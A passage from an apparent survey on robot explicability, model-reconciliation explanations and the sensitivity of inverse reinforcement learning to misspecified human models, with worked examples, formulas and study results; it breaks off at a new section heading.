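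The limit is more robust than the rest of the method because it uses only the robot model. It holds even if the assumed human model is completely wrong. If the person watching the cliff knows that the robot never slips, the detour puzzles them, but the robot loses at most 4 points. With the averages from the rescue maps, a rule that allowed plan costs up to 60 percent above the robot's optimum would permit the compromise at 8.5 and forbid the explicable plan at 16. The search by Kulkarni and colleagues already had a cost ceiling that could serve this purpose, but in the car test they set it high to find the most explicable plans.

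Whether the plan matches anyone's expectations still depends on the estimate. Hanni and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model, that this model has the same states and actions as the robot's own, and that people expect whatever earns the highest return in it. They also equate safety with a high return in the robot's own model, so the limit offers no protection if the robot doesn't know that the cup is full.

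Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, extend the approach to robots that learn by trial and error, and aim to limit danger both during and after learning. They treat the person's model as unknown and replace it with a score learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The method still relies on an assumption about what people expect, because it takes the learned score as given. They did not test the result with users.

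Such a score could also run into the corridor problem if the choices came from both groups. Group A prefers the left corridor to the middle one by only 2, while group B prefers the middle to the left by 8. People choose less consistently when the difference is small, so group B's choices would be more consistent and the middle corridor would get a higher pooled score than the left. The middle would also score higher than the right, because group A prefers the middle by 8 and group B prefers the right by only 2.

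### Expectations that change while the robot works

The methods described so far treat the person's expectations as fixed for the whole task. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, let those expectations change as the person watches. Their example is a robot collecting valuables from a burning building. The supervisor expects the shortest route, which uses a long corridor near the fire, but the robot is sensitive to heat. When it avoids that corridor at the start, the supervisor can work out why, and a later detour around the fire no longer looks strange. The robot therefore doesn't have to follow the supervisor's original expectations throughout.

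The planner begins with a belief $b$, a probability for each model the person might have. At every step, it works out how likely each model makes the robot's next action, and then updates the belief as if the person had seen that action. The plan's score is the average over its $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_A(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{M} P(a_t \mid M)\, b_t(M)$$

The planner subtracts a weighted cost from this score and picks the plan with the best total.

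This also averages over possible people, but it averages probabilities instead of costs, which changes the outcome in the corridor example. For each model, the planner counts only plans that cost little more than the best one. The middle corridor costs 20 percent more than the best plan in both groups' models, so it scores zero if the cut-off is tighter than that. The left and right corridors score one half each. The robot takes one of them, so half the people see the route they expected and the other half see one they think is twice as long as necessary. The middle corridor can win again if the cut-off is looser and the planner also assumes that people judge costs poorly.

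Hanni and Zhang tested their method with 60 people who watched a taxi collect four guests for a convention. Distant guests paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, but traffic was in fact heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time:

| Schedule | Payoff | What participants came to believe about traffic |
|---|---|---|
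| Optimal | 5.2 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable, expectations fixed | −2.4 | Light |
| Explicable, expectations tracked | 4.2 | Heavy |

The taxi that stuck to people's initial expectations fetched all four distant guests and lost money. It also made people more confident in a false belief, so they would presumably expect the same unprofitable behaviour next time. When the taxi tracked their expectations as they changed, it did only 1.0 worse than with its best schedule. Participants who saw the tracked schedule also reported less mental effort, although the evidence for a difference from the fixed schedule was weak ($p \approx 0.06$).

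The planner only predicts the person's beliefs, however. It updates its estimate from the robot's own actions, never from anything the person says or does. In the study, the researchers asked participants about the traffic after every stop, but the taxi's schedule was already fixed. A supervisor who looked away, or who mistook the detour for a navigation fault, would not have the beliefs the planner had calculated.

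The method also needs a list of possible human models that includes the person's actual one. For their experiments, Hanni and Zhang built this list from features of the true robot model that a person might be mistaken about, with one model for each combination of those features. If the list only varies which true facts the person knows, it leaves out extra false beliefs, like the one about Fetch tucking its arm while holding a block.

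### Changing the building instead

Sometimes no plan the robot can carry out will match what the people watching expect. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that cannot fit between two tables. Customers do not know this and expect it to go through the gap. The designer could put up barriers so that customers expect a route the robot can use.

This could also settle the disagreement about the corridors. If the building's manager closes the left and right corridors, both groups will expect the robot to take the middle one. The robot doesn't need to know which group is watching, as long as people can see the barriers and know that it can't get past them. The designer installs the barriers once, whereas the robot would have to take an explicable detour on every trip, so the change makes most sense in places like warehouses and restaurants, where robots repeat the same tasks.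 Barriers also restrict what the robot can do. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that locking a robot in a cage would make its behaviour perfectly explicable but prevent it from reaching its goals.

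## Explanations designed for many possible observers

A robot that cannot tell who is watching can look for an explanation that would work for anyone it might be talking to. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) replaces the single assumed human model with a set of candidates and shows how to search for one explanation that works for all of them. The robot no longer has to guess every belief correctly, but one of its candidates still has to match the person.

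### From one estimate to a set of candidates

The robot starts with the beliefs it is sure the person holds and adds a list of possible ones, each with a probability $p$. A possible belief can concern the starting state, the goal, or a precondition or effect of an action. Deciding for each one whether the person holds it gives one candidate model, so $k$ possible beliefs give $2^k$ candidates. The probability of a candidate $\mathcal{M}_i$ is

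$$L(\mathcal{M}_i)=\prod_{f \text{ held in } \mathcal{M}_i} p(f)\ \times \prod_{f \text{ not held in } \mathcal{M}_i}\bigl(1-p(f)\bigr)$$

The robustness of an explanation $E$ is the total probability of the candidates in which it works, meaning those in which the robot's plan is optimal once the person has heard $E$:

$$R(E)=\sum_{i\,:\,C(\pi,\,\mathcal{M}_i+E)\,=\,C^*(\mathcal{M}_i+E)} L(\mathcal{M}_i)$$

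A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

To illustrate the measure, suppose Fetch is unsure whether the person knows each of the three facts behind its plan: the tucking rule, the crouching rule and the fact that tucking also makes the robot crouch. This gives eight candidates.

| What the robot says | Robustness if the person knows each fact with probability 0.5 | Robustness if they know the crouching rule with probability 0.9 |
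|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The tucking rule | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The side effect | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The side effect and either rule | 1 | 1 |

If the person probably knows the crouching rule, the side effect is a much better single fact to give, because it tells them that the tuck also produces the crouch they expect. The robot can therefore improve its chances by choosing a different fact, without saying more. Only the two-fact explanations are conformant. They are also the two MMEs from the worked example, because the two definitions coincide when every difference between the models is uncertain.

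The product formula assumes that beliefs are independent, but they often are not. Suppose half of all users have read the manual and know all three facts, while the other half know none. Each fact has a probability of 0.5, so the robot calculates 0.75 for explaining either the tucking rule or the side effect alone. In reality, explaining the tucking rule works for everyone, while explaining the side effect works for only half. A conformant explanation avoids this kind of error because it works in every candidate, however likely each one is.

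### Checking two models instead of all of them

Sreedharan and colleagues found that the robot needs to check only the two most extreme candidates. Finding an MCE for each candidate separately is slow because every search involves solving many planning problems. Also, an explanation that works for one candidate may fail for another.

The most permissive candidate model makes the task as easy as possible. It includes every possible starting fact and every possible effect that makes a fact true, and it leaves out every possible precondition, every possible goal, and every possible effect that makes a fact false. The most restrictive model does the opposite. The robot adds an explanation to both models, then checks that its plan is optimal in the permissive one and can be carried out in the restrictive one.

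This is enough because actions in these models can require facts to be true but never false. Any plan that works in some candidate therefore works in the permissive one, so if no plan there has a lower cost than the robot's, no plan in any candidate does. A plan that works in the restrictive candidate also works in all the others. Both extremes are themselves candidates, so the check never rejects an explanation that works for the whole set.

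Suppose Fetch is unsure only whether the person knows the crouching rule, and is certain that they don't know the other two facts. It first tries explaining the tucking rule. In the permissive candidate, moving now requires only a tucked arm, and the robot's four-step plan is optimal. In the restrictive candidate, moving also requires crouching, which tucking does not provide, so the plan fails and the robot rejects the explanation. If it adds the side effect to the explanation, the plan passes both checks. The ordinary MCE search would have stopped at the tucking rule and left some people confused.

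The conformant search saves more time as the number of candidates grows. With two candidates, both methods took about 11 seconds. With 16, finding a separate MCE for each took 936 seconds, while the conformant search took 292.

### The rescue commander and a second teammate

In the rescue example, the robot has to get from P1 to P5. It is unsure whether the commander believes that the passage from P1 to P9 is clear, that the passage from P4 to P5 is clear, that the robot can use its hands, or that it needs them to clear rubble. These four unknowns give 16 candidate models of the commander's beliefs. The conformant explanation consists of three facts: the robot cannot use its hands, it needs them to clear rubble, and the passage from P1 to P9 is not clear.

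The commander already knew that clearing rubble takes hands, so that part of the explanation is redundant, but the robot could not have known this without asking. The third fact may also be redundant because, according to the paper, the commander already thought the passage from P1 to P9 was unusable.

The same method can produce one explanation for two people who disagree, if the robot knows what each of them believes. The robot treats a belief as certain if both people hold it and as possible if only one does. In the example, a colleague inside the building has to hand the robot some tools before it can go to P5. Both the colleague and the commander wrongly think the passage from P1 to P9 is clear and the one from P2 to P3 is closed. The colleague also thinks the robot cannot get from P4 to P5.

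The commander therefore expects the robot to fetch the tools at P10 and go on through P4, while the colleague expects to meet it at P9 and then see it take a long way round. The robot plans to meet at P4. Its explanation corrects all three errors, although the commander needs only two of the corrections. Separate explanations would spare the commander the extra one, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations computed separately may be inconsistent with each other, which could confuse a team that relies on a shared picture of the task.

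Merging two people into one uncertain model can also make an explanation longer than necessary. Suppose one of Fetch's users knows all three facts and the other knows none. Explaining the tucking rule alone would satisfy both. But because they differ on three facts, the merged model has eight candidates, six of which match neither user. Some of those six include the crouching rule but not the side effect, so the search adds a second fact to the explanation to cover them.

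### When an extra fact is worth stating

A conformant explanation has to deal with every candidate, however unlikely. Suppose an explanation works unless the person holds one particular false belief, which they do with probability 0.2. Its robustness is 0.8. Adding a fact that corrects the belief raises this to 1, but the fact is redundant 80 percent of the time. If a missed explanation costs $m$ and a redundant fact costs $r$, the robot should add the fact when

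$$0.2\,m > 0.8\,r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m > 4r$$

For a false belief with probability $p$, the ratio $m/r$ has to exceed $(1-p)/p$. This threshold is 1 at a probability of 0.5, 19 at 0.05, and 999 at 0.001. A robot that always gives conformant explanations behaves as if a missed explanation were worse than any number of redundant facts. This may be right for a robot that could fall on someone, but not for one that reports to a busy commander.

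The calculation changes when there are several such beliefs. If the person might hold any of ten, each with probability 0.2, and any one of them would spoil the explanation, then correcting none gives a robustness of only 0.11. Correcting all ten raises it to 1 but adds eight redundant facts on average, which is worthwhile if a missed explanation is more than about nine times as bad as a redundant fact. Correcting only some of the ten is never better than both correcting none and correcting all, because the explanation is still likely to fail and the robot has added redundant facts.

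Sreedharan and colleagues do not estimate either penalty, so a designer would have to supply the ratio. They suggest making the search penalize facts about uncertain beliefs more heavily, so that it favors explanations made only of facts the person definitely lacks, if any exist.

### Asking before explaining

The robot can also ask the person what they believe. A conditional explanation is a plan for a short conversation. At each point, the robot either asks about one uncertain belief or states a fact, and its next step depends on the person's answers. In the rescue, for example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that the passage from P1 to P4 has collapsed. If the commander does know, the robot's plan is already optimal in all the remaining candidates, so the robot has nothing to explain.

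An ordinary search for branching plans would avoid this question. It adds up the costs of both branches, and if the commander says no, the robot still has to give the full explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the more expensive branch by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{cost of asking} = 1 + \min(c_{\text{yes}}, c_{\text{no}}) + \gamma\,\max(c_{\text{yes}}, c_{\text{no}})$$

Suppose the full explanation has three facts and a yes to the robot's question would make it unnecessary. Without a discount, asking has a cost of $1+0+3=4$, compared with 3 for stating the facts, so the robot states them. With $\gamma=0.4$, the value used in the tests, the cost of asking falls to 2.2 and the robot asks.

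The discount does not depend on how likely each answer is. In this example, asking shortens the average conversation only if the commander says yes more than a third of the time, but with $\gamma=0.4$ the robot would ask even if a yes were very unlikely. The search could instead use the probability that the model already includes for each uncertain belief.

Questions also raise an ethical problem, because the robot asks them partly to find out which of the person's mistakes it can leave uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that someone could see this as lying by omission, though they note that people are also selective when they explain things to each other.

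### Length and speed in simulation

In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the methods on ten problems in each of three domains: stacking blocks, making deliveries and planning for planetary rovers. For each problem, they removed five randomly chosen facts from the robot's model to create the simulated person's model. They then marked three facts as uncertain in the robot's estimate of that person, which gave eight equally likely candidates. Added up over all 30 problems, their results are:

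| Method | Questions asked | Facts stated | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | None | 112 | 253 seconds |
| Conditional | 49 | 89 | 387 seconds |
| Anytime | 60 | 81 | 20 seconds |

Fifty-one of the 112 facts in the conformant explanations concerned beliefs the robot was unsure of. They made up half of the facts in the delivery problems (25 of 50), nearly half in the block problems (17 of 37) and about a third in the rover problems (9 of 25).

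These 51 facts may not all be redundant. The published table sorts facts by whether the robot was certain about the person's belief, and doesn't record whether the simulated person already knew them. If the robot was unsure whether the person knew a fact, and the person didn't, then including it was useful. But at least four of the 51 must have been redundant, because four of the explanations had six facts each, while the person's model differed from the robot's by only five.

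Asking questions reduced the number of stated facts in 17 of the 30 problems and never increased it. But questions also take up the person's time. If a question counts as much as a fact, the conditional method made the exchange longer in 19 problems and shorter in only four. The conditional method is an improvement only if people find a question less burdensome than a fact they may already know. The discount may also have led the robot to ask more questions than were useful.

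The third method, anytime explanation, is faster, but the first explanation it finds may not be the shortest. It makes assumptions about the uncertain beliefs as it searches, and asks the person about them only when it has found an explanation that would work if they were true. If an assumption proves wrong, it uses the answer to narrow the search. In the results, which are for the first explanation found, its total of questions and facts was 141, against 138 for the conditional method, and it was nearly 20 times as fast. That speed could be reason enough to choose it in a rescue, where a commander would not want to wait four minutes for an explanation, let alone the 29 minutes that the slowest conformant search took.

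The figures are rough, and some are inconsistent. In two rover problems, the conditional search produced an explanation with one fact and no questions, while the conformant search produced one with two facts. But a single fact that works without any question should itself count as a conformant explanation.

A more important limit is that the simulations could not have shown a conformant explanation failing. A conformant explanation works for every candidate model by definition, and the researchers set up the simulations so that the person's true model was always one of the robot's eight candidates. The results measure how long the explanations were and how long the robot took to compute them.

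### When the person is not among the candidates

In the 2018 paper, the promise that a conformant explanation will work comes with a condition in brackets: the person's model has to be in the set. Suppose it is outside with probability $q$, and that the robot's probabilities are right for everyone inside. The chance that the explanation succeeds then lies between two bounds:

$$(1-q)\,R(E)\ \le\ P(\text{success})\ \le\ (1-q)\,R(E)+q$$

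The upper bound applies if the explanation works for everyone outside the set, and the lower bound applies if it works for none of them. A robustness of 1 therefore guarantees only that the explanation succeeds with probability at least $1-q$.

The false belief that Fetch cannot tuck its arm while holding a block shows that the lower bound is realistic. None of the eight candidates in the first table includes this belief, and none of the three facts corrects it. If 30 percent of users hold it, an explanation with a calculated robustness of 1 will fail for those users.

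This also affects the decision about the extra fact. Suppose again that the fact corrects a false belief held with probability 0.2, but that 30 percent of people, whether or not they hold that belief, are outside the set and will not understand the plan with or without the fact. The fact now turns a failed explanation into a successful one only 14 percent of the time, so it is worth stating only if a failed explanation is more than 5.7 times as bad as a redundant fact, instead of four times. A robot that overlooks $q$ will state too many facts to correct beliefs in its set.

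The method lets a designer fix this by adding the missing belief to the list. The designer can mark "tucking requires an empty hand" as a possible precondition, even though it isn't in the robot's own model. This doubles the number of candidates to 16, and the conformant explanation gains a third fact, that Fetch can tuck with a block in its hand. The method doesn't require certainty that the person holds the belief, but someone has to think of the belief before it can be added.

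A designer could try to avoid this by listing every belief a person might hold about the robot's actions. Sreedharan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a robot that knows which actions the person has in mind could treat every fact as a possible precondition and effect of each one. An action might require a fact, make it true or make it false, so five actions and six kinds of fact give 90 possible beliefs about the actions alone. The person may or may not hold each belief, which gives $2^{90}$, or more than $10^{27}$, possible combinations.

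With the two-model check, the robot does not have to go through the candidate models one by one, but the explanation would be very long. In the most restrictive candidate, every action requires every fact, so the robot would have to tell the person about many things its actions do not require. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues accept that such a general model is unlikely to give concise explanations. Shortening the list makes the explanation shorter but increases $q$, while the calculated robustness stays at 1.

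### Learning from similar people

Other methods don't need a list of candidates. Ho and Tran's robot learns about the person from how they respond to its explanations. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) collect data from other people beforehand. They show each person some messages about the robot, then one step of its behaviour, and ask whether the step makes sense. A program learns from the answers to predict which messages would make which steps understandable. The robot then looks for the set of messages that is easiest to communicate and should make sense of everything the person has seen it do.

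Their example is a warehouse robot that puzzles a new employee by sometimes leaving its deliveries to visit a docking station, where it recharges and has fragile packages inspected. The robot could explain that the station recharges its battery, but this will not help if the employee thinks the battery is already full. A robot that works from a list of what people might believe would need that mistake on its list, while a robot that learns from data only needs data from people who made the mistake and still marked the detour as puzzling after hearing about recharging.

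This gives the method an advantage when no available message can correct a common false belief. People will keep marking the step as puzzling whatever the robot tells them, so the data will show the failure. However, the researchers assume that the people who supply the data have similar models and that the eventual user's model is like theirs. If new employees supply the data, the system may give an experienced employee the wrong explanation. The probability $q$ is now the chance that the user is unlike the people who supplied the data.

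### Degrees of belief

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give the robot a probabilistic estimate of the person. They write the person's beliefs as logical statements, each with a weight. Situations that satisfy more of the heavily weighted statements are more probable, but no situation has a probability of zero. An explanation has two parts: facts to accept, $\epsilon^+$, and beliefs to give up, $\epsilon^-$. To explain a conclusion $\varphi$, the facts must make it more probable. Where they clash with what the person believes, giving up $\epsilon^-$ must make the facts themselves more probable. The "explanatory gain" adds the two improvements:

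$$G=\log_2\frac{P(\varphi\mid\epsilon^+)}{P(\varphi)}+\log_2\frac{P(\epsilon^+\mid\neg\epsilon^-)}{P(\epsilon^+)}$$

A second measure, explanatory power, adds a bonus if the person already finds the facts plausible and probably holds the belief the robot is trying to correct.

The paper's example uses abstract letters, but it fits the person who thinks Fetch cannot tuck its arm while holding a block. This person believes the robot is holding a block and sees a 50% chance that it can drive. The robot explains that it can tuck its arm and can therefore drive. If the person accepted this, they would be certain of the conclusion, which gives a gain of 1. But they give the explanation a probability of only 0.09 because it contradicts their belief about full hands. If the robot also tells them that this belief is wrong, the probability rises to 0.5 and the total gain to 3.47. The conformant method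 has no such step because it assumes that people accept whatever the robot tells them.

The weights can mean two different things. The researchers argue that the robot is uncertain about what a person believes, and also that people hold beliefs with varying confidence. A robot may think there is a 20 percent chance that the commander is certain a passage is blocked, or it may know that the commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a blockage. In the first case, the robot could ask the commander to find out whether there is anything to correct. In the second, it already knows what the commander believes and can report that the passage is clear.

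The researchers tested their algorithms on planning, scheduling and randomly generated logic problems. They made the human models by deleting between 10 and 50 percent of the statements in the robot's model and cutting parts out of others. Cutting parts out of statements is more realistic than deletion alone because it can create false beliefs as well as gaps. For example, "if the arm is tucked and the torso is down, the robot can move" can become "if the arm is tucked, the robot can move". With a limit of 500 seconds, the probabilistic algorithm found explanations for 28 of the 37 planning problems when the models differed least and 24 when they differed most. Its average time rose from 60 to 90 seconds.

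The tests used random weights and gave the algorithm the altered model as its estimate, with no separate person whose beliefs might differ from it. The researchers assume that the robot already has the weighted beliefs and leave learning them to future work. Even if every situation is given some probability, someone must still list the right beliefs, because the robot can only ask the person to give up a statement that is already in its estimate. If nobody has listed the mistake about tucking with a full hand, the robot will offer its 0.09 explanation without the correction that would make it believable.

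## Mathematical results on how much an error in a human model matters

We can use a short argument to work out how much harm an error in the assumed human model can do when a robot chooses an explicable plan, provided that we measure the error in terms of cost.

### A bound for choosing plans

Let $C(\pi)$ be the cost of a plan in the person's model and $\widetilde{C}(\pi)$ its cost in the assumed human model. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$ for every plan the robot can carry out. The robot picks $\hat\pi$, the plan with the lowest assumed cost, while the person would rate $\pi^*$ best. Then

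$$\begin{aligned} C(\hat\pi) &\le \widetilde{C}(\hat\pi)+e \\ &\le \widetilde{C}(\pi^*)+e \\ &\le C(\pi^*)+2e \end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the limit on the error. The second holds because no available plan has a lower assumed cost than the robot's choice. So the person would judge the chosen plan to be at most $2e$ worse than the best available plan. If the person expects a route that is blocked, even the best available plan may look odd to them, and the bound doesn't cover the difference between that plan and the one they expected.

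The loss can be as large as $2e$. Suppose the robot thinks two routes cost 10 each, while the person thinks the first costs 9 and the second 11. The error is 1, and if the robot picks the second route, the loss is 2. Often the loss is smaller. If the robot attributes group B's view of the three corridors to someone in group A, its costs are off by up to 10, so the bound allows a loss of 20. The actual loss is 10, because the robot takes the right-hand corridor, which this person thinks is 10 worse than the left.

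Small errors add up over a long plan. If the robot misjudges the cost of each action by at most 0.1, its estimate for a 20-step plan can be off by 2, and the bound becomes 4. If the planner minimises its own cost plus $w$ times the assumed human cost, where the designer chooses $w$, its plan is within $2we$ of the best possible total, so errors in the estimate can matter more as $w$ grows.

A similar argument applies when the robot checks whether its plan already makes sense to the person, as long as $e$ also covers plans that only the person thinks possible. If the robot's plan beats every alternative by more than $2e$ in the assumed human model, it is also the best plan in the person's model. With a smaller lead, it may not be.

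### Why one wrong fact escapes the bound

A robot's mistakes about people are usually mistakes about facts, and a small factual error can cause an unlimited error in cost. For the listener who already knew the crouching rule, Fetch's plan cost 4 in the robot's updated estimate but was impossible, and so infinitely costly, in their own model. The robot had overlooked one precondition, but $e$ was infinite, so the bound was uninformative.

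Giving impossible plans a large finite cost doesn't help. If that cost is 100, the error for Fetch's plan is 96, and the bound allows a loss of 192, more than the worst plan could lose.

In the proof, the only errors that matter are how far the robot underestimates the cost of the plan it chooses and how far it overestimates the cost of the plan the person would rate best. A wrong belief about a corridor that neither plan uses does no harm. But a search for the lowest assumed cost favours plans whose cost the robot underestimates, and a missing precondition produces this kind of error. An extra precondition has the opposite effect, so the robot rejects a plan the person would have accepted and settles for another.

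In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) study legible planning, in which a robot acts so that an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing. They assume that every plan in the robot's model has exactly one valid description in the model the observer uses to interpret it. This rules out plans that are impossible in the observer model, and they set aside cases that need reconciliation. But the assumption applies to the robot's own copy of the observer model, so a real observer might still think some plans impossible.

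### Robots that infer what people want

The closest formal sensitivity analyses are of a different task, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers what a person wants from what they do. The robot represents the person's wishes as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step they might take. To infer this function, it needs a behavioural model, a rule for how people act given what they want. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones. A temperature parameter sets how consistently they choose the better actions.

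In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further off. A robot that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong behavioural model did much more harm than any kind of irrationality the robot knew about.

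In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a better model of human behaviour always leads to a better estimate of the reward. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, whose true value is $\theta^*$. The person takes actions with probabilities $p^*$, but the robot assumes probabilities $\tilde p$. The robot then picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely under $\tilde p$. They measure the gap between $p^*$ and $\tilde p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when the two agree.

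Their negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a possible person for whom

$$\sup_{\theta,\,s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde p(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\bigr)<\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

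The robot's model of this person is almost perfect in every situation $s$ and for every reward, yet the robot's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The theorem also requires each observed action to be the one this person was most likely to take, so the result does not depend on the person behaving unusually.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They want a low number if $\theta$ is near 0 and a high one if $\theta$ is near 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, but a quirk makes this person a billion times more likely than the robot assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the robot's model is nearly right overall but wrong about the one action the robot saw.

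Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the construction puts the quirk exactly where the data are. They also prove a positive result under two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downward by at least some amount $c>0$ everywhere, in both the person's behaviour and the robot's model. Then

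$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde p(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)$$

where the right-hand side averages over the situations the person actually gets into. With unlimited data, it is easy to see why. At the true reward, the robot's model fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would, and the divergence measures how much worse. The robot's own estimate is the best fit, and the curvature makes the fit worsen by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from it. If the true reward were further away than the bound allows, it would have to fit worse than it does.

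The bound is linear in the squared error, so the error itself shrinks more slowly: cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the typical distance. Linear also doesn't mean small. For a person whose discount factor (how much a reward loses value with each step of delay) differs from the assumed one, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

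where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. In their grid tests the reward parameter lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9. Unless $c$ is above about 110, the guarantee is empty there.

Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less appealing as $\theta$ rises, it does not become more appealing again at higher values. Hong and colleagues found that this assumption fails even in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get a disastrous result without knowing it.

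Their experiments gave better results than the worst case. They simulated people moving through grids who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over their movements, and people playing a moon-landing game who misjudged its physics or were still learning. In each case, smaller errors in the behavioural model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They then collected landings from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards a model fitted to these players, its estimate of the landing site improved. However, this tested only models between near-perfect play and the pooled behaviour of ten people, and a robot could be wrong about a player in many other ways.

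### Errors with no safe size

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard behavioural models are robust to. Let $f$ be the model the robot assumes and $g$ the rule the person follows. The robot sees $g(R^*)$, the behaviour produced by the true reward $R^*$, and learns some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Their theorems assume finitely many states and actions and unlimited data.

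A robot that assumes a person behaves optimally has no protection against any error in that model. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns a reward with the right optimal behaviour, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the robot also needs to rank worse courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about the temperature, which describes how erratic the person is. An error of any size in the temperature is harmless, because a more erratic person looks like one with weaker preferences. But if the robot has the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about what the person's actions do, it is no longer guaranteed to learn even the right optimal behaviour.

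In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar result. Their next paper showed that it need not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance $d$ between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies (rules for acting) identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and close to 0.5 for almost any two unrelated rewards. The assumed model is $\epsilon$-robust to the person's real behaviour if, apart from some technical conditions,

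$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\; d(R_h,R^*)\le\epsilon$$

For Boltzmann rationality, this holds exactly when $g=f\circ t$ for some change $t$ that moves each reward by at most $\epsilon$. The person may depart from the model's predictions, but only by acting as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a condition of this kind. If a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data.

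The 2024 theorem on discounting shows that a model with discount factor $\gamma_1$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to a person with a different discount factor $\gamma_2$ for any $\epsilon<0.5$, however close the two factors are. It assumes that the person's actions make some difference, that reward functions can take any form, and that the behavioural model is unaffected by shifts of reward between steps that cancel out after discounting, as all the standard models are.

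The paper illustrates this with a choice between a direct route and a detour in two legs. With numbers added, let the direct route be worth 5, and suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89:

| | First leg | Second leg | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| What the robot may infer | −890 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

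The person takes the detour. With a discount factor of 0.90, both rewards explain this choice equally well, so the robot can't tell them apart. But under the person's own discount factor, the inferred reward wrongly makes the direct route look better. If the opposing rewards were larger, an even smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same mistake.

A parallel theorem covers errors about what actions do, which are closer to the mistakes an explaining robot makes. For example, someone on a grid may believe the floor is slippery, so that a move right takes them straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal chances. They lose 1 for going straight right and gain 2 for either diagonal. On the left, they gain 1 for going straight and lose 2 for either diagonal. They expect a move right to earn them 1 on average, so they go right. A robot that assumes they believe the floor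 is firm infers that they like moving straight right, when on a firm floor they would rather go left.

Skalse and Abate also show that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward in a behavioural model, the model cannot guarantee a good estimate of the reward when the observed behaviour is slightly disturbed. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who slightly prefers coffee act almost alike, so a small error in observing their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

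Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' positive theorem measures distance between reward parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank everything in opposite order. They also point out that usually more than one reward fits the data, and call strong log-concavity an opaque condition. The condition excludes cases like the detour, where two rewards produce the same behaviour, because the fit is then flat between them and $c$ is zero. So the bound applies only where the robot could already tell the candidate rewards apart.

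The negative theorems, however, describe the worst case, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Such a pair can be unrealistic, since few people want to lose 890 now to gain 1,000 a moment later. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove such pairs. For example, if only one step can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the designer then has to be sure that the remaining rewards include the person's real wishes. Conformant explanations have the same difficulty with their set of candidate models.

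### Literal and pedagogic people

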